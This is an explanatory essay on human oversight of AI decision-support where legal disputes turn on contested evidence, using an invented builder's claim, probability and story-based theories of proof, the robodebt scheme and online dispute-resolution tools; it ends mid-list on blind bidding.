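# Human oversight of AI decision-support in legal disputes that turn on interpreting evidence

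## Facts, law and machines in a legal dispute

If the parties to a legal dispute do not settle it, someone with authority has to decide who is right. Often the parties agree about the law but disagree about what happened, such as whether a driver was over the limit, a customer received the goods, or a client ordered the work. The decision-maker then has to read documents, hear or read what people say about them, and judge what the evidence shows. Researchers have written programs that apply legal rules since the 1970s. Newer programs can read and write ordinary language, so they can also help with the evidence, and some draft the whole decision. Human oversight here means the arrangements under which a person checks, approves or can undo what the software produces.

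How much oversight a dispute needs depends a good deal on which part of the decision the software has taken over.

### Finding facts, applying rules, using discretion

In an invented example, a builder claims $18,000 from a homeowner for extra work on a house. The homeowner says she never ordered it. The record contains an email to the builder in which she wrote "go ahead as discussed", photographs of the site, and an invoice the builder sent six weeks late.

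Whoever decides this case must first find the facts, including whether the homeowner ordered the extra work, and then apply the law. In its simplest form, the rule is that she owes the price only if she ordered the work, though real building contracts usually add conditions, such as a requirement that changes be in writing. Some decisions also involve discretion, a choice among outcomes that the law permits. For example, a tribunal that has found for the builder may be free to give the homeowner time to pay.

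Discretion and fact-finding both call for judgment, but they can go wrong in different ways. If one tribunal gives the homeowner three months to pay and another gives her six, both may have acted properly. But the question of whether she ordered the work has only one correct answer, and a tribunal that gets it wrong has made a mistake even if nobody can ever prove it.

Software has long been good at the middle task. Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa (2021), in *Justice, Trade, Security, and Individual Freedoms in the Digital Society*, use the drink-driving law of Victoria, Australia, to show why. A driver who has held a licence for at least 36 months loses it if their blood alcohol is above 0.05%. A driver who has held one for less than 36 months loses it for any alcohol. At a reading of 0.04%, a driver licensed for two years would lose the licence, but a driver licensed for ten years would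 keep it. A program needs only the reading and the age of the licence to apply the rule correctly every time. Speeding fines are even more automated, since a camera records the offence and software issues the fine with no person involved.

All this assumes that the reading is right. If the driver contests the test, the program cannot resolve the dispute, because its rule starts from a blood-alcohol figure and includes no method for deciding whether that figure is accurate. In the Northern Territory Local Court's *Brennan v Benjamin* (2007), a driver gave evidence of how much she had drunk, and her lawyer argued that this bore on the accuracy of the reading and on whether the instrument was working. The local statute barred general attacks on breath-testing instruments that are in good order and properly used, but it did not stop a defendant from bringing evidence about the particular instrument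 used on the day. The court therefore had to weigh the driver's account of her drinking against the instrument's reading.

Legislators can narrow such arguments. One Queensland provision, set out in a judgment on the Queensland Judgments site, made the instrument's certificate conclusive unless the driver proved that the instrument was defective or that the operator had misused it. That leaves far less to dispute and would make the ordinary case easy to automate, but someone must still decide whether the exception applies.

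Courts can disagree about a measurement even when it is well supported. Jones (1994) describes a woman whose blood sample showed 256 milligrams of alcohol per decilitre, about five times the Victorian limit. A second analysis confirmed the figure, and a DNA profile confirmed that the blood was hers. A medical specialist in alcohol diseases disputed the result for the defence, and the lower court acquitted her. The appeal court unanimously convicted her and sentenced her to four weeks in prison. Both courts had the same limit to apply, but they differed on how far to believe the evidence.

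A program can also apply a sound rule to an unchecked fact. Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa give the example of "robodebt", an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The software averaged a person's annual earnings, taken from tax office records, compared the average with the fortnightly income the person had reported, and sent out debt notices without further human scrutiny. They illustrate the problem with a graphic designer who had no work for nine months and then earned A$12,000 in three months. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is about A$460 a fortnight, including those when she earned nothing and truthfully reported nothing. Although the averaging looked like arithmetic, it was a false finding of fact about her income in each fortnight.

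This matters for a common way of choosing what to automate. In 2007 work summarised in the same chapter, Kannai, Schild and Zeleznikow sorted legal decisions by whether the options are limited, whether the terms are well defined, and whether the answer is yes-or-no or a matter of degree. When the options are limited, a program that follows rules suits clear terms, and one that learns from earlier cases suits unclear terms. For some questions, such as what is best for a child when parents separate, the chapter advises against automation altogether. The scheme is sensible, but it is based on the rule and not the evidence. Drink-driving is among the easiest decisions to automate under this scheme, yet a contested breath test is still hard to decide. The builder's claim likewise involves a very simple rule and a real dispute over the evidence.

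The line between fact and law is not always clear. Lawyers call a term "open-textured" if nobody can fix its scope before applying it. Everyone may agree on what the homeowner wrote and what both parties had said beforehand, but still disagree about whether those words amount to an "order", which is partly a question about what the term covers. A program that answers that question does more than look up a rule.

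### Who decides, and how sure they must be

A judge decides disputes in a court, with powers that come from the state. A tribunal member does similar work in a body that handles one kind of dispute, such as tenancies or small claims, usually with simpler procedure. An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties agree to appoint and whose decision, called the award, binds them. Disputes can now also be decided on online platforms, by a court official, someone the operator has hired, or a program. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims* (Tan, Paterson and Webb, 2025) uses "online dispute resolution" broadly, to cover virtual courts, online negotiation, mediation and early evaluation, and automated decisions.

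Many small disputes never reach a hearing. In a documents-only case, the parties send in written statements and exhibits, and the decision-maker works from those alone. This is cheaper and quicker than a hearing. Documents-only cases are the natural place to try out automated help with facts, because nobody can question witnesses in person anyway and the whole record is in a form that software can take in.

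Whoever decides will sometimes be left unsure, and the law has two devices for that. The burden of proof settles which side loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt; in the example it falls on the builder, who is making the claim. The standard of proof settles how sure the decision-maker must be. In most civil disputes it is the balance of probabilities, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The legal blog post *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008) reports Lord Carswell's observation, in a House of Lords case of that year, that the common law recognises only these two. (That is the English position. American courts use a middle standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some civil matters.)

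The civil standard of proof does not rise with the seriousness of the allegation. An unlikely event takes more evidence to prove simply because it is unlikely. In Lord Hoffmann's example, it takes better evidence to show that an animal in a park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian, but the test in both cases is which is more probable. 4BC's *Re B (Children)*, a barristers' chambers' note on the leading English case, attributes the need for more evidence to common sense, not to a rule of law. The UK Supreme Court has since confirmed that the same standard applies when deciding who harmed a child, and that a court errs if it demands more than that standard because the allegation is grave.

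In *In re B (Children)*, the 2008 decision that the chambers' note discusses, Lord Hoffmann also said that the law works with only two values, 0 and 1. He wrote, "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden of proof meets the standard, the law treats the fact as having happened, and otherwise as not having happened. So a tribunal that thinks it 51% likely that the homeowner ordered the work awards the builder the full $18,000, if nobody disputes the price. At 49% it awards nothing, rather than 49% of the claim ($8,820).

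A small error in a probability estimate near 0.5 can therefore change who gets the whole sum in dispute. This is also true when software produces the estimate. A person or a machine still has to turn a figure such as 0.55 into a finding.

### The kinds of software

**Rule-based systems**, also known as expert systems, store legal knowledge as IF–THEN statements written by people. Tan and colleagues note that such a system contains an expert's version of the law, not the law itself. *FærdXel* (2024) presents a recent example for Danish traffic law. The program answers a question by working back through the rules that could settle it. It displays the steps as a tree in plain language, so a user can inspect the argument without knowing the code. However, someone has to know the system's internal language to enter the facts of a new case. The main advantage of rule-based systems is that a person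 can find and correct a wrong rule.

Case-based systems compare a new problem with earlier ones, noting similarities and differences, and adapt the old solution. The method suits terms that no rule defines precisely. *Reflections on My Journey in Using Information Technology* (Zeleznikow, 2019) describes IKBALS, a system that advised on injured workers' claims in Victoria. Its second version combined rules with past cases to handle such terms. Designers usually describe each case by a set of factors, which the program weighs and compares.

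**Machine learning** systems find patterns in data about past cases without anyone writing out the rules. Zeleznikow's group built an early one, Split-Up, to model how Australian Family Court judges divide property after a divorce, a field in which judges have wide discretion. Split-Up combined rules with neural networks, which are sets of simple connected units that a training program adjusts until their output fits the past decisions. Zeleznikow writes that it was hard to collect enough cases and to generate an explanation once the system had reached a result. He also writes that in the mid-1980s he believed robots would replace judges, and that it took him many years to give up the idea.

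**Large language models** (LLMs) are also neural networks, trained on very large amounts of text. A user types a question or supplies a document, and the model generates a reply in ordinary language. It can summarise a file, list the arguments on each side or draft a decision. It can also hallucinate, which means inventing a statement or a source and presenting it as real. Tan and colleagues worry about this most for consumers, who may have neither the time nor the experience to check what a chatbot tells them.

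For disputes about facts, the important difference between LLMs and older systems is the input they can use. Older systems generally need a person to turn the evidence into inputs first. A rule-based system for building disputes would ask whether the homeowner ordered the extra work. The builder would answer yes, the homeowner would answer no, and the program could not proceed. An LLM can take the email, the invoice and, if it handles images, the photographs, and write a paragraph arguing that together they do or do not show an order. The quality of that paragraph still has to be tested, but it is an attempt at fact-finding, which older systems mostly left to people.

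It also weakens the objection, made by Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa in 2021, that machines could neither give reasons for their decisions nor explain them. A language model will now give reasons for any result on request. But those reasons may not be what produced the result, and that is harder for a reviewer to check than whether the text reads well.

### How much the person does

Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa distinguish decision support, which helps a person decide better, from decision-making systems, which automate the process and leave the user a minimal role. This distinction is useful, but the same LLM could do either job, depending on what happens to its output. The scale below has five steps.

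| Human involvement | The builder's claim | Is a person in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides unaided | A tribunal member reads the record and writes the decision | No machine takes part, so there is no loop |
| Person decides with support | Software summarises the record or sets out each side's points; the member decides | Yes |
| Person approves a machine draft | Software writes the findings and the order; the member signs, changes or rejects them | Yes |
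| Person hears appeals only | The software's order takes effect; a person looks at the case if the loser appeals | No |
| No person | The software's order takes effect and no person reviews it | No |

The last column uses "human in the loop" in a strict sense, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, instead define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, which could include someone who hears an appeal. They adopt this definition because most regulators think in those terms, but call it problematic because people affect these systems in many other ways. They distinguish it from "on the loop", where a person oversees the process, and "off the loop", where nobody does. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*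 applies the phrase to the European right to obtain human intervention in an automated decision, even when the intervention comes after the decision.

The strict meaning is better for contested facts because an appeals-only system relies on the losing party to act. A homeowner who wrongly loses must notice the error, understand that she can challenge it, and think $18,000 worth the trouble. If she does nothing, no person ever looks at her email. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) described a plan of this kind in Estonia, in which an algorithm would analyse the documents that the parties uploaded and decide contract claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. The accounts from 2019 and 2021 describe a project still being designed, although writers often cite it as a working "robot judge". Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa remarked on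 how little information there was about it.

The two middle steps both count as "in the loop", but they leave the person with different work. A tribunal member who gets a summary still has to reach a conclusion about the email, while one who gets a finished draft starts from somebody else's conclusion and has to find a reason to depart from it. A signature satisfies the strict definition even if the member never opened the exhibits, but effective oversight requires a reviewer with the record, the time, the skill and the authority to reach a different result. Reviewers often can't control whether they have these. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements involve many technical design choices and can fail for reasons the human does not control, and it warns against making that person the scapegoat for such failures.

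## What interpreting evidence involves

To check a finding of fact, whether a person or an AI wrote it, a reviewer has to know which judgments went into it. Some concern a single exhibit, such as whether the homeowner's email is genuine, while others concern what the exhibits show together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that legal systems have many rules about what a court may receive as evidence, but that fact-finders must draw on principles from outside the law to resolve the factual dispute itself.

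### Four judgments about one item

An item of evidence is relevant if it bears on a disputed fact. Under Rule 401 of the United States' Federal Rules of Evidence, it must make a fact more or less probable than it would otherwise be. The homeowner's email easily meets this low standard. James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century American scholar of evidence, argued that the law has no test for relevance and leaves the question to logic and general experience. If he was right, developers cannot program a system to judge relevance by copying out a legal rule.

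An item's meaning is what it shows if it is genuine. What the homeowner authorised by writing "go ahead as discussed" depends on what she and the builder had discussed, which the email does not record. The psychologists Hastie and Pennington point out in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that nobody can assess one statement in isolation, because its meaning depends on several related statements, often from witnesses who are not equally believable.

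Credibility is how believable an item of evidence is. A witness may lie, but an honest witness can also misperceive or misremember. A document's credibility depends on whether it is authentic and unaltered, and an instrument's on whether it was working. David Schum's *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* therefore treats the credibility of tangible evidence separately from that of testimony.

Weight is how much an item of evidence counts towards the conclusion. (Lawyers also use the word for whether all the evidence together is enough, and some scholars use it for how complete the evidence is.) An item's weight can change with the rest of the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a husband with a history of beating his wife. If she died in a fall from an escalator while out shopping, his history probably has no bearing on whether he was responsible, but it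 matters a great deal if she died of injuries at home and the question is whether she fell down the stairs or he attacked her.

Any one of these judgments can be wrong even when the others are right. The email may be relevant, authentic and written by an honest person, but a tribunal will still go wrong if the email was about a different job. A reviewer who checks only that each exhibit exists and that the draft quotes it correctly would miss that mistake.

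### Drawing the argument

John Henry Wigmore, an American law professor, published a method in 1913 for charting how a whole body of evidence supports a conclusion. The analyst writes each proposition as a short sentence, numbers it, and places the numbers on a chart with the disputed fact at the top. Lines run upwards from each piece of evidence to the proposition it supports. Wigmore used different symbols for testimony, circumstantial evidence, facts that explain an item away, and facts that corroborate it. Other marks show how strongly the analyst believes each step.

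A chart of the builder's claim would have "the homeowner ordered the extra work" at the top. The next level down would be "her email approved the extra work", supported by two further propositions, that she wrote the email and that she and the builder had already discussed the extra work. The text of the email supports the first, but the second may have only the builder's word behind it. The other side of the chart would show the late invoice, along with a general belief that builders usually bill promptly for work a client has ordered. If the builder says his bookkeeper was ill, the chart would include that as an explanation that weakens the inference from the late invoice.

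One objection to the chart is that it takes a lot of work, since even a small case produces dozens of propositions. A more serious objection is that the chart doesn't determine the answer. Two people can agree on every box and line and still disagree about how strong the inferences are, and so about who should win. Wigmore accepted this, and claimed only that a chart could show what someone believed and how they had reached that belief, not what they ought to believe.

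That is still useful for review, because the builder's chart shows at once that the email supports the claim only through a conversation that may rest on one party's word. A reader could easily miss this gap in a well-written paragraph.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Unlike the chart, probability theory provides a rule for combining the items, Bayes' theorem. The theorem's simplest form uses odds. Odds of 3 mean that one possibility is three times as probable as the other.

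posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering an item of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The legal scholar Richard Lempert explained it using blood types. Suppose the blood at a crime scene is type A, the accused has type A, and so does half the suspect population. The scene blood is certain to be type A if the accused is guilty and has a 0.5 chance of being type A if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If only a quarter of the population had type A, the ratio would be 4. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

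One attraction of the method is precision. *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* (Pandya, 2025), a handout for law students, introduces the probabilities as an alternative to vague words such as "weak" and "strong".

The table below applies the rule to the builder's claim, using invented ratios. The tribunal starts from even odds. It thinks the email is three times as probable if the homeowner ordered the work as if she did not. It thinks the six-week delay in billing is half as probable if she ordered the work. The photographs show that somebody did the work, which nobody disputes, so their ratio is 1. The last column shows the result if the email is about another job.

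| | Email is about the extra work | Email is about another job |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 1 |
| Email | × 3 | × 1 |
| Late invoice | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Photographs | × 1 | × 1 |
| Posterior odds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that she ordered the work | 60% | 33% |
| Result | Builder wins $18,000 | Builder gets nothing |

(To turn odds into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds: 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6.)

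The exhibits are the same in both columns. The outcome changes because of how the tribunal reads four words in an email, and the formula cannot help with that reading.

Scholars also disagree about whether evidence like the photographs is relevant. Under Lempert's test the photographs are irrelevant because their ratio is 1, yet a tribunal would surely look at them. Ronald Allen, an American evidence scholar, raised this point with the example of an accused man who drove to a certain town. The prosecution says he went there to commit murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both accounts equally well, but courts would still admit evidence of it. One reply is that the ratio was never meant to be the only test, and that evidence can also be relevant because it helps the court understand the other evidence.

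### Where the ratios come from, and when they multiply

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent once we know whether the homeowner ordered the work. In either case, learning about the email must not change the probability of a late invoice.

Suppose the builder also produces a diary entry, "client says go ahead", which he wrote after reading the email. A careless analyst might give the diary a ratio of 3 as well. The odds would rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and the probability from 60% to 82%, even though the diary only repeats the email.

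Courts have made this kind of mistake with serious consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied assumed probabilities for six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10), a moustache (1 in 4) and a yellow convertible (1 in 10), and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968 because features such as a beard and a moustache tend to go together and nobody had a reliable source for the individual figures. In England, the paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury trying Sally Clark that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the figure for one death, 1 in 8,543, as if nothing in a family's genes or surroundings could make a second death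 more likely after a first. The jury convicted her of murdering her two sons, and she later won on appeal.

The usual remedy is to assess connected items together. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, notes that the theory does not require fact-finders to treat each item separately, and that they can evaluate evidence jointly or in groups when the pieces depend on one another. In the builder's case, the email and the diary would share one ratio, probably close to that of the email alone.

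The harder problem is that no procedure supplies the ratios. Blood types are an exception because laboratories have counted them, but nobody has counted how often homeowners write "go ahead as discussed" when they have ordered extra work and when they haven't. The 3 in the table is a judgment expressed as a number, and the result depends on it. With the late invoice at 0.5, the builder wins if the email's ratio is 2.1 and loses if it is 1.9. I doubt any tribunal could tell those two ratios apart.

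Starting from even odds is also a judgment, though it looks neutral. If a tribunal knew that only two in five claims like this one are genuine, the prior odds would be 2 to 3 and the posterior odds exactly 1, so the builder would lose because he bears the burden of proof. Using such a figure may also be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if prior probabilities depend on demographic information, members of some groups will lose on evidence that would not have been enough against anyone else.

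Supporters of the probability account, known as legal probabilists, reply that they are not asking tribunals to invent exact figures, because a fact-finder can use a range. If the email's ratio lies anywhere between 1.5 and 5, the builder's probability runs from 43% to 71%, so the case is too close for the exhibits to settle without a firmer view of the email. Probability theory also exposes mistakes that sound like common sense. Suppose an unconnected person's blood has a 5% chance of matching a stain by coincidence. If the chance that a defendant was the source was 1% before the test, a match raises it to only about 17%, not the 95% that the coincidence figure seems to imply.

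Another objection concerns claims with several parts. If a builder must prove both that the homeowner ordered the work and that she agreed the price, and each is 70% probable and independent of the other, the chance that both are true is 49%, so he has not proved the whole claim even though he has proved each part. The legal scholar Edward Cheng answers that the tribunal should compare the builder's full account with each alternative separately. The alternatives are that she ordered the work without agreeing the price (21%), agreed the price without ordering the work (21%), or did neither (9%), and the builder's account is more probable than any one of them. But together the alternatives add up to 51%, so a tribunal that follows Cheng can find for a party whose account is more likely false than true.

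### Comparing stories

Hastie and Pennington found that jurors who are given no formula for weighing evidence build a story, a sequence of events linked by motives and causes, and choose the verdict that fits it best. *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) describes what makes jurors accept a story. It should have coverage, meaning that it accounts for the evidence, and coherence, meaning that it is complete, free of contradictions, and consistent with what usually happens in the world. Jurors become more confident if the story is also unique, with no other coherent account available.

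In the builder's dispute, his story might be that he and the client agreed to the extra work on site, she confirmed it by email, and he was slow with his paperwork. Hers might be that "as discussed" meant the next stage of the original job, and that he billed for extras only when he found he was over budget. The late invoice fits her story better, but her story makes it harder to explain why a builder would do $18,000 of work that nobody had asked for.

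The evidence for the story model comes mostly from experiments with mock jurors. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports that mock jurors summarised a trial as a narrative, not as a list of points for and against, and that jurors who reached different verdicts had built different stories. In another experiment, mock jurors were most likely to convict when they heard the prosecution's evidence in the order of events and the defence's evidence witness by witness, and least likely when the researchers swapped the two orders. In an unpublished study, 75% convicted after an opening statement that prepared them for the prosecution's story, and 40% after one that prepared them for the defence's.

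Those results support the model as a description of how jurors reason. They are also the main reason to distrust stories as a method of interpreting evidence, because the order in which a lawyer presents the evidence has nothing to do with what happened. Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources, and recommend that judges instruct jurors on it. They believe that judges also use stories, though judges seemed to spend more time on credibility. That comparison is tentative because it comes from four judges and two trials.

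The warning also applies to drafts written by software. A language model can turn a jumbled file into a clear chronological account, and in Hastie's experiments that kind of order made a case more persuasive. A reviewer would have to ask whether the account is convincing because of the exhibits or because of how it is written.

### Relative plausibility

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, another American evidence scholar, have developed the comparison of explanations into a general theory of legal proof called relative plausibility. Under this theory, the fact-finder in a civil case decides whether the claimant's explanation of the evidence is better than the defendant's by considering how much of the evidence each explanation covers, how simple and consistent it is, and how well it fits with background knowledge. The fact-finder compares whole explanations, and so does not have to multiply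 the probabilities of their parts.

Pardo and Allen (2007), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, argue that explanation is more fundamental than probability, and that probability accounts depend on it. For example, someone must think about why a builder might bill late, whether from disorganisation or second thoughts about the price, before they can summarise that reasoning by giving the late invoice a ratio of 0.5.

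Critics complain that the theory is vague because it does not say how to trade simplicity against coverage, or how much better one explanation must be. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, is inclined to agree that relative plausibility is the best account of legal proof, but objects that Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, offer no testable hypotheses or data for what they present as an empirical claim. *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* raises the question of whether the qualities that make an explanation attractive also make it likely to be true, which matters more to a tribunal. Building disputes, for example, are often messy, and the simpler account may just leave things out.

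In *Clarifying relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo answered twenty published commentaries, including complaints of ambiguity, by giving more detail about the theory and its scope. Lazic instead tries to reconcile the two camps by arguing that relative plausibility describes the task and probability describes one way to carry it out. If a person's plausibility judgments meet some basic consistency conditions, such as not depending on the order in which they consider the evidence, the ratio of the two plausibilities behaves exactly like posterior odds.

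This seems right, but it doesn't provide the missing numbers. It means that a tribunal should avoid counting the diary and the email twice even if it prefers stories, and should ask what would explain each exhibit even if it prefers numbers. The two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Allen and Pardo accept that formal models can be useful, and some of their opponents accept that context and judgment help determine the figures.

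### When a high probability is not enough

Most people who consider the following examples think statistics alone should not win the case, even though statistics would sometimes be enough if the civil standard of proof simply meant a probability above 50%.

In the gatecrasher case, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses. A spectator picked at random has a 50.1% probability of not having paid. If that were enough proof, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, including against the 499 who paid.

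In the hypothetical Blue Bus case, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and so cannot say which company owned it. Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest. The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her is 80%, yet few people would hold the company liable on that figure alone. The example resembles a real Massachusetts case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945).

Scholars disagree about what is missing. Some say that the evidence is not about the defendant as an individual, because it applies equally to every spectator at the rodeo. Others say that it is suspiciously thin, and that a claimant who brings nothing else has probably not looked. This explanation fits Mrs Brown's case, since she might have found a timetable or another witness, but it fits the rodeo less well, because there we assume that no other evidence exists. A third group is concerned with incentives,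 because if market share decided such cases, the largest bus company would pay for every unexplained accident, however carefully its drivers drove.

A minority, including the philosophers Larry Laudan and David Papineau, regards this intuitive preference for traditional evidence as an unjustified bias. Eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and people who would reject an 80% statistic will accept a witness who is right less often than that. Jonathan Koehler and Daniel Shaviro have argued that using statistics would make verdicts more accurate overall. Other writers doubt that statistical and traditional evidence can be clearly separated, because believing a witness also means relying on how often similar witnesses are right. Courts have also been inconsistent. Some American appellate courts have upheld convictions that rested on little more than a DNA match from a database search. In *Sindell v.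 Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California court used market shares to assign liability among drug companies when nobody could show whose product had harmed the claimant.

The minority has a good case on accuracy, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence still matters for software. Suppose a program reports a 60% chance that the builder will win. If it based that figure on the email and the invoice, as in the table, the homeowner can contest it by showing that the email was about another job. Nothing she says about the email would change a figure based on the success rate of builders in past disputes. A reviewer who sees only "60%" can't tell which method the program used.

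### Which group to count

Anyone who relies on a statistic about a group also has to decide which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For example, it could all be true that Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses in town, only 30% of those on the street where the accident happened, and none of those running at that hour.

A court faced this problem in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at New York's JFK Airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his body. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried in total. The prosecution's expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport and calculated a 99% probability that he had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on the earlier trips. But Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors as a group smuggle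 very little heroin. The smugglers seem the better comparison, though the statistics alone do not establish this. Another expert objected that experienced smugglers might carry more than beginners, in which case the data would overstate how much Shonubi carried on his early trips. Nobody could check this because the number of trips the 117 had made was not recorded.

Statisticians have proposed ways to choose the group. James Franklin would define it by every feature linked to the outcome in the data. Cheng would have the court use standard tests for comparing statistical models to pick the better of the groups the parties propose. Both methods need good data, which are rarely available in small disputes. In the builder's case, the ratio for a late invoice might come from all builders, from small firms, or from this builder's own past jobs. If he always bills six weeks late, the delay is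 almost no evidence either way, and its ratio should be close to 1. With the email's ratio at 3, the builder's probability would then rise from 60% to 75%.

Allen and Pardo claim that their theory avoids the problem because it does not assign numbers to evidence, but this is only partly convincing. Anyone who calls a late invoice suspicious is comparing the builder's behavior with what is normal for some group of builders, even without writing down a figure.

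### A correct figure with the wrong meaning

Data need interpretation, just as emails and witness testimony do. Australia's robodebt scheme, which averaged annual income, is an example.

An example shows how the averaging could produce a false debt. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights, and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Since she earned nothing in those fortnights, she is entitled to the full $550 for each.

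Her income for the year was $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. At $1,000 a fortnight she would be $850 over the threshold, so the benefit would fall by $425, to $125. The software would calculate that she was overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights and owed $425 × 13 = $5,525, when in fact she owes nothing.

The annual figure was relevant and came from a credible source, the tax office, but the mistake was about what it meant. The records would show a total of $26,000 whether she had earned $1,000 every fortnight or $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then nothing. The figure's likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, which means that on its own it gave no reason to prefer the even pattern.

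The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the class action settlement put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this. In an earlier case, *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the information behind one woman's alleged debt could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed it. In the terms used here, this was a failure of proof, since the arithmetic was correct but there was no evidence for the assumption it relied on.

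A 2023 Royal Commission report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. It also criticised the scheme for shifting the work of proof to the people who received notices. Officials had previously asked employers for payroll details when the records did not match. Under robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years before, to show that the average was wrong. In Britain's Post Office Horizon cases, too, people had to challenge figures from a computer system that the courts had been too ready to believe.

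## How decision-support and online dispute-resolution tools deal with disputed facts

The robodebt software had a person's annual income but could not determine what she had earned in a given fortnight. Most software for legal disputes similarly lacks a way to establish what happened. If a builder says a homeowner ordered extra work and she denies it, the program can accept one version as true, help the parties settle without resolving the question, predict the result from earlier cases, refer the question to a person, or read the documents itself. Many services combine two or three of these methods.

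### Accepting an answer or a record

The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) in British Columbia, Canada, is a public tribunal that works mostly online. Its process starts with the Solution Explorer, a free, anonymous, rule-based questionnaire. The user answers simple questions, and the program returns legal information, letter templates and the right claim form.

The builder would say that the homeowner had ordered work and not paid for it. The program would treat that as true, explain his options and offer him a letter of demand to complete. If the homeowner used the same tool and said she had ordered nothing, it would give her information based on her answer. Both sets of information could be legally correct, although they assume opposite facts.

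This does little harm as long as the output is only information, but the letter can do more harm. Zeleznikow and Esteban de la Rosa describe it as formal and legal-looking, and it looks the same when the answers behind it are false. A homeowner with no lawyer might pay because of how it looks.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* records 35,146 uses of the Solution Explorer in the year to March 2025, of which 25% led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people resolved their disputes themselves. Some probably did, but the other 75% must also include people who gave up and others who were only browsing.

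Online marketplaces also accept an input as true, but that input is a record neither party wrote. *Intelligent Legal Tech to Empower Self-Represented Litigants* (Schmitz and Zeleznikow, 2021) lists eBay and the payment company PayPal among the early users of online dispute resolution. In a typical dispute, the buyer says the parcel never came and the seller says it did. Under both companies' long-standing rules, the seller generally wins if the carrier's tracking record shows delivery to the address on the order, and the buyer generally gets a refund if the seller has no such record. For expensive orders ($750 or more in the United States), the seller also needs a signature.

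The platform checks whether the tracking record shows delivery, which is easier than determining whether the buyer received the parcel. The two answers usually match, but they differ if a thief takes the parcel from the doorstep, so that the buyer can lose despite telling the truth, or if an untracked parcel arrives and the buyer denies it. Queensland's rule on breath-test certificates works in much the same way.

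A rule like this has the advantage that everyone knows beforehand what proof they will need. A seller, for example, can pay for tracking. A building platform could make extra work payable only if the client has signed a change order. The builder's claim would then fail at once, because he has only an email. That would be cheap and predictable, and fair to builders who knew the rule before they started. But nobody would consider what "go ahead as discussed" meant, and if the client did order the work, she would get $18,000 of it for free.

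### Settling without answering the question

Parties can also end a dispute without anyone deciding what happened. In blind bidding, each of them secretly gives the program a figure, and the program looks only at how far apart the figures are. The American company Cybersettle made the method well known from the late 1990s, mainly for insurance claims. The details vary between services, but a common version goes like this:

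1. The parties agree on a tolerance, for example 20% of the claimant's demand.
2. The claimant enters the lowest sum he will take, and the respondent enters the highest sum she will pay. Neither sees the other's figure.
3. If the offer equals or exceeds the demand, or falls short by no more than the tolerance, the case settles at the midpoint.
4. Otherwise the program reports only that there is no deal, and the parties may try again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

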